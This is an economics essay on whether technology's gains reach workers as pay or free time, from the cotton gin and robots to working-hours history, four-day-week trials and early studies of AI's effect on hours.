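Whitney gained little from the cotton gin because planters copied it, and a loophole in the patent law kept his partners from winning a case against them until 1800. The people who owned land and enslaved workers gained the most, because the gin made both more valuable. The owner of a new technology is not always in the best position to profit from it. Today, chip suppliers may be better placed to profit from AI than the companies that build it.

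The cotton gin was one of several causes of slavery's expansion, along with British demand, new kinds of cotton and the seizure of Native American land. Olmstead and Rhode cite research suggesting that cleaning cotton was less of a bottleneck than most histories assume. *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South* (Bisno, 2026) adds that very few historians have studied the machine itself in depth.

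For enslaved people, the law mattered more than the cotton gin. *The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu, 2025) uses a model of the American economy to estimate that emancipation raised the welfare of the enslaved by about 1,200 per cent and national output by 9.1 per cent. In the model, it also eliminated slaveholders' profits and reduced free workers' welfare by 0.7 per cent. Emancipation didn't change the gin, but it allowed people to leave, and many moved to other industries or to the North. For those who stayed, freedom was often incomplete. *Cotton Gin and the Expansion of Slavery* (Abbott, 2018) describes how landowners used false accounts and racial violence to keep tenant farmers in debt.

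### American pay since 1948

Dean Baker cited the United States between 1947 and 1973 as a precedent for widely shared growth. In *Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker's Pay* (2015), Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to trade unions, compared the growth of pay and productivity during and after that period. From 1948 to 1973, productivity rose by 97 per cent and the typical worker's hourly pay and benefits by 91 per cent. From 1973 to 2014, productivity rose by 72 per cent and typical pay by only 9 per cent. For a worker earning the equivalent of $20 an hour in 1973, pay that kept up with productivity would have reached about $34 by 2014, while 9 per cent growth would have brought it to about $22.

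The comparison sets ordinary employees' pay against the output of the whole economy, so the gap between them combines several effects. Bivens and Mishel separate these using median pay, the pay of the worker in the middle. They attribute more than two thirds of the gap to rising inequality, both among employees and between labour and capital. The rest arose because consumer prices rose faster than the prices of what the country produced, as they had in industrial Britain. Bivens and Mishel blame the inequality on political choices, such as letting unions weaken and letting the minimum wage fall behind prices.

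In *Productivity and Pay* (2017), the economists Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers found that typical pay still grows faster when productivity does. Using averages over several years and allowing for unemployment, they estimated that from 1973 to 2016, each extra percentage point of productivity growth went with 0.7 to 1 point of extra growth in median pay. For production workers and others without supervisory jobs, the figure was 0.4 to 0.7.

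Both findings can be true. Suppose weaker unions, or anything else, hold typical pay growth down by one percentage point a year. Pay then stands still when productivity grows by 1 per cent, and grows by 1 per cent when productivity grows by 2 per cent. Each extra point of productivity growth adds a full point to pay growth, yet the gap between pay and productivity widens every year. Faster productivity growth would help workers, and so would removing whatever holds their pay down.

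Stansbury and Summers estimate that median pay would have been about 40 per cent higher by 2016 if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace. It would have been about a third higher if pay had stayed as equal among employees as in 1973, and less than a tenth higher if income had still been divided between labour and capital as it was before. Much of the American gap is therefore between ordinary employees and highly paid ones, although the blog Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) compares these decades with Allen's Britain. Pay and capital income can't be fully separated, since executives often receive part of their pay in shares.

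They also used their data to test whether technology caused the gap. If it did, the gap should have widened most when productivity was growing fastest, but they found little sign of this. The test works well for detecting technology that replaces workers while raising productivity a lot, but it would probably miss the "so-so automation" that worries Acemoglu and Johnson, which hardly raises productivity.

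### Robots, telephones and patents

Studies of a single technology can better isolate cause and effect. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. A local boom or slump might affect both robot adoption and wages, so they predicted each area's exposure to robots from its existing industries and how quickly the same industries in Europe were adopting robots.

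One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of an area's population in work by about 0.4 percentage points and wages by about 0.8 per cent, relative to other areas. Those other areas gained a little from cheaper goods. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between areas to account for this gain, and estimated national falls of 0.2 percentage points in the share of people in work and 0.42 per cent in wages. American industry added roughly one robot per thousand workers in the period, so robots explain only a small part of the slow growth in pay, though the effect could still be large for a car worker in Detroit.

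The effects of robots have varied by country. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) found that across 17 countries, robots raised productivity and lowered prices without a detectable fall in total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and colleagues, 2021) found that in Germany, new service jobs made up for the factory jobs lost. Many existing employees moved to new tasks in the same plant, while the loss of factory jobs mainly affected young people entering the labour market. Strong German unions and works councils may explain the difference from the United States. But Germany also exports cars and machinery on a large scale, so its factories could sell much of the extra output abroad.

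Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced telephone operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the American network. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), compared cities that made the change at different times. Operating a switchboard had been one of the most common jobs for young women, and most of those jobs disappeared. Young women who came of age afterwards were still as likely to find work as before, for example as secretaries or in restaurants. But ten years after the change, women who had already been operators were more likely than similar women elsewhere to have left paid work or to be in a lower-paying occupation.

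This is encouraging evidence that a labour market can absorb a shock, even during the Depression. But the cities changed over one by one, and the switches could do only one kind of work. Secretarial jobs were available because the switches could not do them. An AI system that could do both operators' and secretaries' work would leave workers with fewer other jobs to move into.

*Who Profits from Patents?* (2019), by Patrick Kline, Neviana Petkova, Heidi Williams and colleagues, examines how a successful firm shares its gains with its own staff, which neither of the studies above shows. It uses tax records to compare firms whose patent applications the US patent office initially allowed with similar firms whose applications it initially rejected. A valuable patent raised both the firm's income and its workers' pay. The workers got about 30 cents of each extra dollar available to divide between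 them and the firm.

Men and employees in the top half of the pay scale received most of that money. People who had worked at the firm since the year of the application got about twice the average share, while starting pay for new recruits did not rise. Kline and colleagues think firms share gains with the people who are hardest to replace. Many patents cover new products rather than ways of saving labour, so the 30 cents is not a forecast for AI. But if this explanation is right, an AI system that captured what experienced employees know would weaken their claim to a share of the gains, because they would be easier to replace.

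### The falling labour share

Labour's share of income can fall because machines replace workers, but also for several other reasons. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman showed in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014) that the share had fallen in most countries since the early 1980s. They attribute about half of the fall to cheaper capital, particularly computers, which led firms to use more machines and fewer people. This explanation requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one, and they estimate it at about 1.25. Most studies suggest it is below one, in which case cheaper capital would have raised labour's share.

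David Autor, David Dorn, Lawrence Katz and colleagues argue in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020) that very productive companies have been winning customers from less productive ones. Suppose one firm pays out 70 per cent of its income as wages and another 50 per cent. If the second grows from a fifth of the industry to three fifths, the industry's labour share falls from 66 to 58 per cent, although neither firm has changed the share it pays its workers. In the American data, most of the fall came from the growth of firms with low labour shares, and it was largest in the industries that became most concentrated. Technology may have helped these firms grow, but so may weak competition policy.

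Matthew Rognlie found in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015) that housing explained essentially all of the long-run rise in capital's share of income in the large rich economies, after subtracting wear and tear on buildings and machines. National accounts count rent from homes as capital income, including an estimated rent for people who own the home they live in. The rise therefore went to homeowners and landlords, and had little to do with who owns robots.

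Some of the fall in labour's share of income may come from how statisticians measure it. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin estimated in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013) that about a third of the drop in the main American measure came from how it divides self-employed people's income between labour and capital. American statisticians also now treat spending on software and research as investment, and count the income from it as capital's. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng found in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020) that the long decline disappears without this change. However, if companies do own more valuable software than they used to, the new method may reflect a real shift of income to owners.

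These explanations overlap, so their effects cannot be added up, but they do make the labour share alone poor evidence of how much income automation has moved to owners. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that labour's share in England fell from over 80 per cent in the late sixteenth century to under 60 per cent in early industrialisation, then recovered to 65. They think the recent American fall, from about 65 to 60 per cent, might also prove temporary, though the English decline took about two hundred years.

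### Does growth raise wages by itself?

Acemoglu and Johnson's *Power and Progress* rejects what it calls the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that workers automatically share in the gains from new technology. It argues that they share in the gains when two conditions hold. First, the technology must make employers want more workers, usually by creating new tasks for people as well as automating old ones. Second, workers need enough power, through unions, votes or both, to obtain part of the gain.

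The first condition depends on the difference between average and marginal productivity. A warehouse run by robots and one security guard has very high output per worker. But a second guard would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one or to outbid other employers for the first. Wages depend on how much an extra worker adds, which automation can reduce even while it raises average output per worker.

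New tasks have mattered. *New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and colleagues, compared old and new lists of job titles and found that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu and Johnson also see new tasks creating work in Victorian Britain, where railways and heavy industry needed engineers, clerks and repairers. The evidence from cotton fits too, since mechanical spinning helped weavers while there was still weaving to do by hand.

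Slavery is an extreme case, but it is strong evidence that workers need power to gain from higher productivity. Enslaved people's productivity quadrupled over sixty years, yet this growth did not raise their pay because they could not leave. People who believe that higher productivity raises wages could reply that they assumed a free labour market, in which employers compete for workers. But they would then be conceding that the law has to give workers at least the power to quit.

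Britain's history gives less clear evidence on whether workers need more power than that. On Allen's figures, real wages grew by 0.86 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860, but many working men in the towns did not get the vote until 1867, and unions lacked secure legal status until 1871. Growth, investment and new kinds of work seem to have started the rise in wages before workers had much political power, although votes and unions may well have strengthened it later. The gains came late for some workers, since a weaver who was 25 when wages in his trade began to collapse was nearly 60 by 1840.

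Evidence from twentieth-century America better supports the argument about power. In *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (2020), Stansbury and Summers themselves argue that weaker unions and tougher shareholders reduced the extra pay that workers received at profitable firms. They estimate that this extra pay fell from about 12 per cent of the income produced by non-financial companies in the early 1980s to about 6 per cent in the 2010s. Summers is a former US Treasury secretary, so the idea that power affects pay is not confined to critics of capitalism.

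Education is a serious rival explanation for the good decades. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argue in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008) that American pay became more equal when the supply of educated workers grew faster than industry's demand for them, and less equal when that supply grew more slowly. Unions were strong in the same decades, so the two causes are hard to separate. Education does less to explain why workers with similar skills earn more at one firm than at another, which is where bargaining matters most.

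There is less evidence for Acemoglu and Johnson's further claim that societies can choose which technologies they get. Inventors do respond to incentives. Acemoglu and Restrepo found in *Demographics and Automation* (2022) that countries with rapidly ageing workforces develop and adopt more robots, because middle-aged factory workers become scarce. This shows that firms economise on scarce workers, much as Lafargue said of the Manchester mill owners, but not that a government can persuade firms to invent tools that make workers more valuable.

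It also means that Acemoglu and Johnson's two conditions can conflict. A union that wins higher pay gives the employer a stronger reason to automate its members' jobs. Those members may then lose their jobs sooner, unless the union also has a say in which machines the firm buys or in what happens to the workers they replace.

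## What made working hours fall in the past?

Workers can take their share of a productivity gain as free time instead of pay. The history of working hours differs from that of pay. Hours rose in Britain as industry grew, then fell in every rich country after 1870. Since the 1970s they have fallen much further in Western Europe than in the United States.

### Longer years, then shorter ones

Voth (2001), in *The Longest Years*, used court records to estimate working hours in the eighteenth century, because nobody kept general records of them. Witnesses to a crime usually told the court what they had been doing when they saw it. If crimes happened at random times, the share of witnesses who were working would match the share of waking hours that people spent at work. If 45 per cent of witnesses were working and people were awake for 16 hours a day, the average working day would be 7 hours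 and 12 minutes, with days off included in the average. But crimes cluster at certain times, so Voth gave more weight to the hours with few reports.

By this method, English workers averaged 2,576 hours a year in 1760, 3,328 in 1800 and 3,356 in 1830. The 1830 figure is equivalent to working more than 64 hours every week of the year. It rests on only 194 witnesses, and the true increase since 1760 could be anywhere from 138 to 1,422 hours, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size. In London the working day hardly lengthened, but people worked more days, giving up many holidays and the custom of taking Mondays off. Voth calculates that average living standards did not improve between 1760 and 1830 if the loss of leisure is counted against them.

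Nearly all of the increase in working hours that Voth estimated came before 1800, when few people worked in factories, although Marx blamed machines for the long working day. The historian Jan de Vries thinks households chose to work more so that they could buy new goods such as tea and sugar. But many households may have had to work more because food was expensive and their families were growing.

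Huberman and Minns (2005), in *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds*, traced what happened next.

| Annual hours per worker | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1973 | 2000 | Fall, 1870–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2,792 | 2,214 | 2,186 | 1,837 | 1,797 | 36% |
| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 1,849 | 1,443 | 54% |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 1,808 | 1,463 | 55% |
| United Kingdom | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 1,919 | 1,653 | 40% |
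| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 1,942 | 1,878 | 39% |

The early figures cover full-time workers, while those from 1950 onwards include part-timers, so some of the later fall comes from the growth of part-time work.

### Why higher pay can shorten the week

If a woman's wage doubles from $20 to $40 an hour, an hour off costs her $40 in lost pay instead of $20, which is a reason to work more. Economists call this the substitution effect. But she is also richer, and richer people usually want more free time, which is called the income effect.

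The two effects are easier to separate if her rent also goes up by $800 a week on the day her pay doubles. If she keeps working 40 hours, she can buy exactly what she could before. But since an extra hour now pays twice as much, she might decide to work 45. If her landlord then cancels the increase, she is $800 a week better off and might cut back to 34 hours. The substitution effect added 5 hours and the income effect took away 11. Compared with before the raise, she has six more hours of free time a week and earns $1,360 instead of $800.

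*Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2016) reports that hours have fallen by slightly less than 0.5 per cent a year across countries, a rate that halves them in about 150 years. If pay grows by 2 per cent a year, a 40-hour week shrinks to about 34 hours in the 35 years it takes pay to double. People have taken most of the gain as goods and a little of it as free time. The paper shows that unchanging tastes could produce this pattern, provided the income effect is always slightly stronger than the substitution effect. *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos) finds that the income effect explains more of the difference in hours between rich and poor countries than taxes do.

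Both results come from models in which people choose their own hours. A mill worker could not choose to leave at four o'clock while the engine ran until six, so workers' preferences could shorten the day only if employers competed by offering shorter hours or workers acted together. The income effect also depends on workers receiving the income.

### Unions, votes and laws

John Stuart Mill explained in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) why workers might need a law to get hours they all wanted. Suppose everyone would be better off working nine hours a day for the pay they now get for ten. If most people stopped at nine, anyone who worked a tenth hour would earn extra. Enough people would work the extra hour to make ten hours normal again, at the old daily pay. Mill did not recommend such a law at the time, but his argument resembles Cohen's point that one firm cannot easily shorten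 hours on its own.

Britain's Ten Hours Act of 1847 covered only women and teenagers in textile mills, but it also shortened many men's days because the mills could not easily run without the workers it covered. Some owners got round it by employing women and teenagers in relays, until Parliament fixed the times of day when they could work and allowed a slightly longer week in return. By 1870 the average working week was about 57 hours in Britain and 72 in Belgium, which had no comparable law. Britain was also richer, so the law does not explain the whole difference.

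The eight-hour day is a better test of the two explanations. In the European countries that Huberman and Minns studied, the average working week fell by 8 hours in the 43 years before 1913, and by another 10 in the 16 years after. Incomes grew far too slowly in those 16 years for the income effect to explain the second fall. The First World War had made unions much stronger and left governments afraid of revolution, and in 1919 the new International Labour Organization adopted the eight-hour day as a common standard. Gilmore's *The working week in manufacturing since 1820* finds the same sudden drop in factory hours, and a later one when the five-day week spread.

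Britain and the United States never ratified the eight-hour standard, yet their working weeks fell by 9 and 10 hours. British unions won shorter hours directly from employers. In America, the war had cut off immigration, and the resulting labour shortage helped unions and made employers compete for workers. Workers' bargaining power therefore seems to have mattered more than whether a country passed a general law.

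Huberman and Minns find that both wages and political power affected working hours before 1900. A 10 per cent rise in pay was associated with a working week about 35 minutes shorter. Hours also fell more in European countries where more people voted, though that result is statistically weak. International trade was extensive in this period, but Huberman (2004), in *Working Hours of the World Unite?*, found that trade before 1913 did not lead countries to compete by lengthening hours. This finding bears on Bertram's worry that foreign competition would undermine limits on hours.

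The US Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 discourages long hours without banning them. Since 1940, employers have had to pay the workers it covers one and a half times the normal wage for each hour beyond 40 in a week. At $20 an hour, a firm that needs 400 hours of work can employ ten people for 40 hours each, which costs $8,000, or eight people for 50 hours each, which costs $8,800. But if the firm lowers the basic wage to $18.18, a 50-hour week costs the same $1,000 per person as it did before the law. The economist Stephen Trejo found in 1991 that employers partly adjust wages this way. The Depression had already cut the average American week to about 37 hours by 1938, so the law's main effect was probably to stop long weeks from becoming normal again.

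France reduced its standard week from 39 hours to 35 in 2000, starting with larger firms, mainly to create jobs. The economists Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá compared larger firms with small ones, which had until 2002 to comply. They found no increase in total employment, and some workers took second jobs. Later governments made overtime cheaper, and many full-time employees still work more than 35 hours. A law can change hours quickly, but this one lacked the broad demand for free time that had supported the eight-hour day.

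### Why do Americans work more than Europeans?

In the early 1970s, Western Europeans of working age worked about as much as Americans. By the early 2000s, Americans averaged 25.1 hours a week, Germans 18.7, the French 18.0 and Italians 16.7. These averages include people without jobs and weeks spent on holiday. Productivity had grown on both continents, so productivity growth alone can't explain the gap.

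*Why Do Americans Work So Much More Than Europeans?* (Prescott, 2004) attributes most of the difference to taxes. If an American keeps $60 of an extra $100 and a French worker keeps $40, the French worker loses less money by taking time off. Ordinarily a tax also makes people poorer, which pushes them to work more. In Prescott's account, the government returns most of the money as benefits and services, so this effect largely disappears.

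Prescott's explanation requires people to respond very strongly to taxes. In the example, French workers keep a third less of each extra $100. For that to explain why they work 28 per cent fewer hours, each 10 per cent cut in take-home pay would have to reduce hours by about 8 per cent. In *Work and Leisure in the U.S. and Europe*, Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote (2005) know of no study of men within a single country that finds a response close to that size. Women's hours respond more to taxes, but European men cut their hours too. In The Wall Street Journal's *Why Do Americans Work More Than Europeans?* (2004), Prescott adds that the amount of work in Spain rose by 12 per cent after the country flattened its taxes in 1998. Spain was also recovering from very high unemployment at the time, so much of that increase might have happened anyway.

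Alesina and colleagues give more weight to unions and regulation. When European industries shrank in the 1970s and 1980s, unions demanded that workers share the remaining jobs, under slogans such as "work less, work all". If a factory with 100 workers has only 3,200 hours of work a week, it can keep 80 people for 40 hours or all 100 for 32. The policy does not seem to have raised employment, partly because unions also asked for higher hourly pay to make up for the lost hours. But it did produce long holidays, which averaged 7.8 weeks a year in Germany, compared with 3.9 in the United States. Legally required time off accounts for about 80 per cent of the difference in weeks worked, and about 30 per cent of the difference in total hours.

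Countries with strong unions usually also have high taxes, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Alesina and colleagues followed several countries over time and found that the apparent effect of taxes disappeared once they accounted for unions or regulation. With so few countries, this result is only suggestive. They also argue that people value holidays more when their friends and family are off at the same time. If so, Americans might also want longer holidays but be unable to arrange them individually. People in countries that required more holiday reported slightly higher life satisfaction.

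Huberman and Minns think the split between American and European working hours is much older than the 1970s. Americans in 1910 worked about 30 per cent more than the French in 1950, although income per head was $5,000 in both cases. Europeans already had more than twice as many days off in 1900. Huberman and Minns suggest that Americans, Canadians and Australians lived closer to their work, so each working day involved less travel. Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, uses New Zealand's history to argue that Huberman and Minns give government policy too little credit. Geography might explain an old difference between continents, but it can hardly explain why the gap widened so much after 1970.

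About half of the gap in working hours between America and other rich countries has closed since the 1990s. Birinci, Karabarbounis and See (2026), in *Why Do Americans No Longer Work So Much More Than Non-Americans?*, compare hours per working-age person in 20 other rich countries with the American level. The average fell from 99 per cent of that level in the 1970s to 85 per cent in the 1990s, then rose to 92 per cent in the 2010s. The recovery came entirely from more people having jobs, while hours per worker fell slightly further behind the American figure. Europeans have therefore kept their long holidays while more of them have taken jobs, so short hours do not require high unemployment. Changes in tax rates played only a minor role in most of the countries that Birinci and colleagues studied in detail. Taxes may well affect who takes a job, but unions and laws better explain how many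 hours a year employed Europeans work.

### Why Keynes's fifteen-hour week did not arrive

Income per head is now about six times its 1930 level in the United States and four to five times in Britain, within the range Keynes predicted for 2030. But Americans still average 34 hours of work a week, only four fewer than in 1950, according to *AI will not give you Fridays off* (Schawbel, 2026).

His forecast looks somewhat better when hours are averaged over a whole adult life. According to Our World in Data, American workers since 1940 have gained time mostly through holidays, leave and earlier retirement. At the annual hours in the table for 2000, someone who works for 40 of their 60 adult years averages about 24 hours a week over those 60 years in the United States and 19 in Germany. Both averages are still above the fifteen hours he forecast, and much of the free time comes in old age.

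In 1929 the average working week was about 48 hours. If hours fall by half a per cent a year, the week will not reach the 15 hours Keynes forecast until the 2160s. His main mistake was about how people would use their higher incomes. An American could earn the average income of 1930 in about six hours a week today, but few people want to live as people did then. Most want cars, modern medicine and larger homes. Keynes also expected people to care less about keeping up with their neighbours as everyone grew richer, but they seem to care at least as much.

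Unequal pay explains some of the shortfall, since typical American pay has lagged far behind productivity since 1973. If pay had kept up, and workers had responded as they did before 1900, the working week would now be about two hours shorter, which is only a small part of the reduction needed to reach fifteen hours. Inequality could also lengthen hours directly, because workers gain more from a promotion when pay differs widely between ranks.

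Employers have reason to resist short weeks because training and American health insurance cost about the same for someone who works 20 hours as for someone who works 40, so two half-time employees cost more than one full-time employee. Workers who would give up some pay for more free time may not find a good job that lets them. Many people also like their work, or at least the companionship and status that come with it. These explanations can all be true, and the European experience suggests that an important one is that workers lack a way to choose shorter hours together.

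### Machines at home

Housework is a useful comparison because a family usually owns its washing machine, and no employer profits from the time it saves. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that a century of household technology had made American women's housework less exhausting but not much shorter. Stoves saved the work of chopping wood, which men and boys had done. Washing machines replaced laundresses and commercial laundries, and families began to change their clothes more often. Cars allowed shops to stop delivering, so women drove to them instead.

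Later evidence supports Cowan for the period she knew best, but women's housework did eventually shrink. The economist Valerie Ramey estimated in 2009 that American women aged 18 to 64 spent about 6 hours a week less on housework and childcare in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 hours less by 2005. Men spent 13 hours a week more in 2005 than in 1900. The average across the whole population rose slightly over the century. Appliances probably made it easier for women to take paid jobs. Women's hours at home fell fastest as they took those jobs, so much of the time they saved went into other work.

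In 2007, Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst used time diaries to estimate that American men had gained 6 to 9 hours of leisure a week since 1965, and women 4 to 8. Men gained theirs mainly from less paid work, and women from less housework. This makes Keynes's prediction look a little less wrong, since counting only paid hours misses much of what women gained. It also complicates the argument that ownership of machines determines who gets the time they save. Families owned their household machines, but rising standards and an unequal division of chores still absorbed much of the time saved.

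### The four-day-week trials

Some employers have tried giving their staff more time off without cutting pay. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* describes the usual model as "100–80–100", in which staff produce all of their previous output in 80 per cent of the hours for full pay.

The largest study of the four-day week appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2025. According to Common Dreams' *Largest Trial Yet Finds Four-Day Workweek Boosts Worker Well-Being*, it covered 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, and 12 comparison companies that kept their usual hours. The organisations looked for ways to work more efficiently, then tried the new schedule for six months. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction, mental health and physical health improved, but the comparison companies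 did not see the same changes. Allwork.Space's *This Four-Day Workweek Study Proves Less Hours Can Mean More Productivity* (2025) reports that 67 per cent of participants felt less burned out, 41 per cent had better mental health and 38 per cent slept better. People whose hours fell by eight or more a week improved the most.

Many workers in the four-day week trials did not get a full extra day off. Soon's *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?* reports that average hours at the participating companies fell from 39.2 to 34.0, a cut of 13 per cent rather than the 20 per cent that a full day off would bring. To keep output the same, each hour would have to produce about 15 per cent more. The lead researcher, Wen Fan, told Scientific American in *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* that the team had wondered whether staff would rush their work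 and become more stressed, but stress fell.

The main weakness is that the companies volunteered. A firm that expects the change to fail will not sign up, and one with money to spare can hire extra people to cover the lost hours. Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review File* records that the journal first rejected the study, partly because the original version had no comparison group. Adding the 12 companies only partly fixes this, since nobody assigned firms to the two groups at random. The reviewers also objected that six months is short, and that employees who want to keep their day off have a reason to report that they feel better. Popular Science's *Four-day work week benefits workers and employers, new study shows* mentions that Juliet Schor, one of the researchers, also sits on the academic board of 4 Day Week Global, which organised the trials.

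The benefit to workers is still believable, because other studies of shorter hours at full pay found similar results. A 2026 review, *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, found significant improvements in mental health in 9 of the 11 studies that measured it, and in work-life balance in all 11 that measured it. None found significant harm. The evidence on output is much weaker. Schawbel cites an American trial in which company revenue rose by 8 per cent, but revenue can rise for many reasons in six months. The trials show that some firms can save their employees' time and give it to them as time off, but they cannot show that most firms would do so while their competitors stayed open five days a week.

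### Will AI shorten the week?

In 2026 several business leaders predicted that AI would shorten the working week further, as Keynes had expected. Schawbel reports that Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, foresees a week of three and a half or four days within a few decades, and that the investor Anthony Scaramucci expects three or four days. Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates has suggested two days. Mark Dixon, who runs the office company IWG, said a shorter week would come "no time soon", because he expects firms under pressure from rising costs to fill any time that AI frees with new tasks. Schawbel agrees, and says that personal computers and the internet spread work into evenings and weekends instead of shortening it.

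If hours keep falling by half a per cent for every 2 per cent rise in productivity, as they have in the past, productivity would have to roughly quadruple to cut the working week from five days to three and a half, as Dimon forecasts. That would take about 70 years at 2 per cent annual growth, or about 30 years at 5 per cent. Gates's two-day week would need productivity to rise about fortyfold. This rough calculation assumes that pay keeps up with productivity and that people keep their jobs.

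The working week of European workers fell by ten hours between 1913 and 1929, with much slower growth than Dimon's forecast requires. Their unions demanded shorter hours, and their employers still needed them at work. Schawbel is right that new technology has not shortened the week by itself, but he goes too far in calling the forecast of a shorter week "almost certainly wrong".

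## Is AI reducing work so far, and who keeps the saved time?

In the past, working hours fell mainly when workers had the power to insist on it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have tried to measure whether AI is shortening the working week. Their results seem to conflict. People who use AI at work mostly say it saves them a little time, but official records in Denmark show no fall in their hours, and time diaries in the United States suggest that people in the jobs most suited to AI now work longer.

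### How much time AI saves

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Chatbot users reported saving an average of 25 minutes on the days they used one. Their average saving was only 2.8 per cent of working hours, or about an hour in Denmark's usual 37-hour week, partly because the typical user used a chatbot only every third or fourth day. The saving ranged from 6.8 per cent for marketing staff whose employers encouraged AI to 0.6 per cent for teachers whose schools did not encourage it.

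Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, got a similar figure from a survey of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used AI for work in the previous week saved 3.8 per cent of their working time on average. They made up 37 per cent of workers, so the saving across the workforce was 1.4 per cent. About half of the users saved almost nothing, while a few saved more than 20 per cent.

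Controlled experiments have often found much larger gains, of 15 per cent or more. Experimenters tend to choose tasks that AI does well, such as drafting a document or answering customers' questions, but a real job includes many other tasks. In Korea, a single task accounted for about 70 per cent of the time a typical user saved.

Both surveys rely on people's own estimates, which can be badly wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 programming tasks. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. Only 16 programmers took part, and the tools have improved since, so the result is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers' speed today. But it suggests that a reported saving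 of 3 or 4 per cent could be far from the true figure.

### Do people then work fewer hours?

Humlum and Vestergaard checked their survey against official monthly records of pay and hours, comparing chatbot users with similar non-users in the same occupations. Users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9 per cent more than non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed, and the gap did not change afterwards. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), an updated version of their paper, uses records up to December 2024 and rules out an average effect of more than 2 per cent on either pay or hours. The same was true of daily users and of those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

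Such a comparison would miss any change that affected users and non-users equally. If AI had reduced the demand for all office clerks, for example, both groups might have lost hours. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also looked at the 11 occupations as a whole, and found that their share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at 20 per cent. The records still might not show when salaried employees leave work early.

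*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used a US government survey in which people record what they did the previous day in 15-minute intervals. It ranked occupations from 1 to 100 by how far generative AI could help with their tasks, then compared diaries from 2022 and 2023. Each step up the ranking went with an extra 0.075 hours of work a week after ChatGPT's release. Someone three quarters of the way up therefore gained 3.75 hours of work a week and lost 3.85 hours of leisure, relative to someone a quarter of the way up.

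This is a very large effect for a technology that few people were using. In a February 2024 survey, only 20 per cent of employed Americans said they had ever used ChatGPT for work. If 40 per cent of workers in the more exposed jobs used AI in 2023 and nobody in the less exposed jobs did, each user's week would have had to grow by more than nine hours to produce an average gap of 3.75 hours. Employers may have begun to expect more from everyone, including people who did not use AI, but it seems more likely that something else also changed in office jobs between 2022 and 2023. Jiang and colleagues allow for changes within each state and industry, but not for a change that affected office occupations in all of them.

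They found smaller effects over a longer period, from 2004 to 2023. They measured exposure by having a language model compare each occupation's tasks with about 9,000 influential AI patents. The same step between occupations was associated with 2.25 extra hours of work a week. When they compared each occupation with itself as its exposure grew, the figure fell to about 1.15 hours. The lower estimate is more believable, though it mostly concerns older kinds of AI.

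Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye saw how AI can lengthen the working day at one American technology company with about 200 employees. Ye observed the staff for eight months and carried out more than 40 interviews. She told Laura Counts, a writer at Berkeley's business school, that people took on tasks that a colleague would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent instructions to AI at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, because starting a task had become so easy, and they kept several tasks going at once. Often nobody had asked them to do this. Many found it exciting at the time, but in hindsight they felt busier and less able to switch off.

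Ranganathan and Ye studied only one technology company, so they cannot show how common this is, and they had no similar company without AI for comparison. But their account offers an explanation that the diaries cannot, which is that a tool that makes each task quicker also makes it tempting to start more.

### Why faster work can mean longer work

Jiang and colleagues tested three explanations for the longer hours. One, the substitution effect, is that AI makes an hour of work more productive, which gives both the worker and the employer more reason to add another. In support of this, they found that hours and hourly pay were both higher in occupations where AI helps workers more than it replaces them. The link with pay remained when they compared each occupation with itself over time, so it does not just reflect the high pay that managers and analysts had long before AI.

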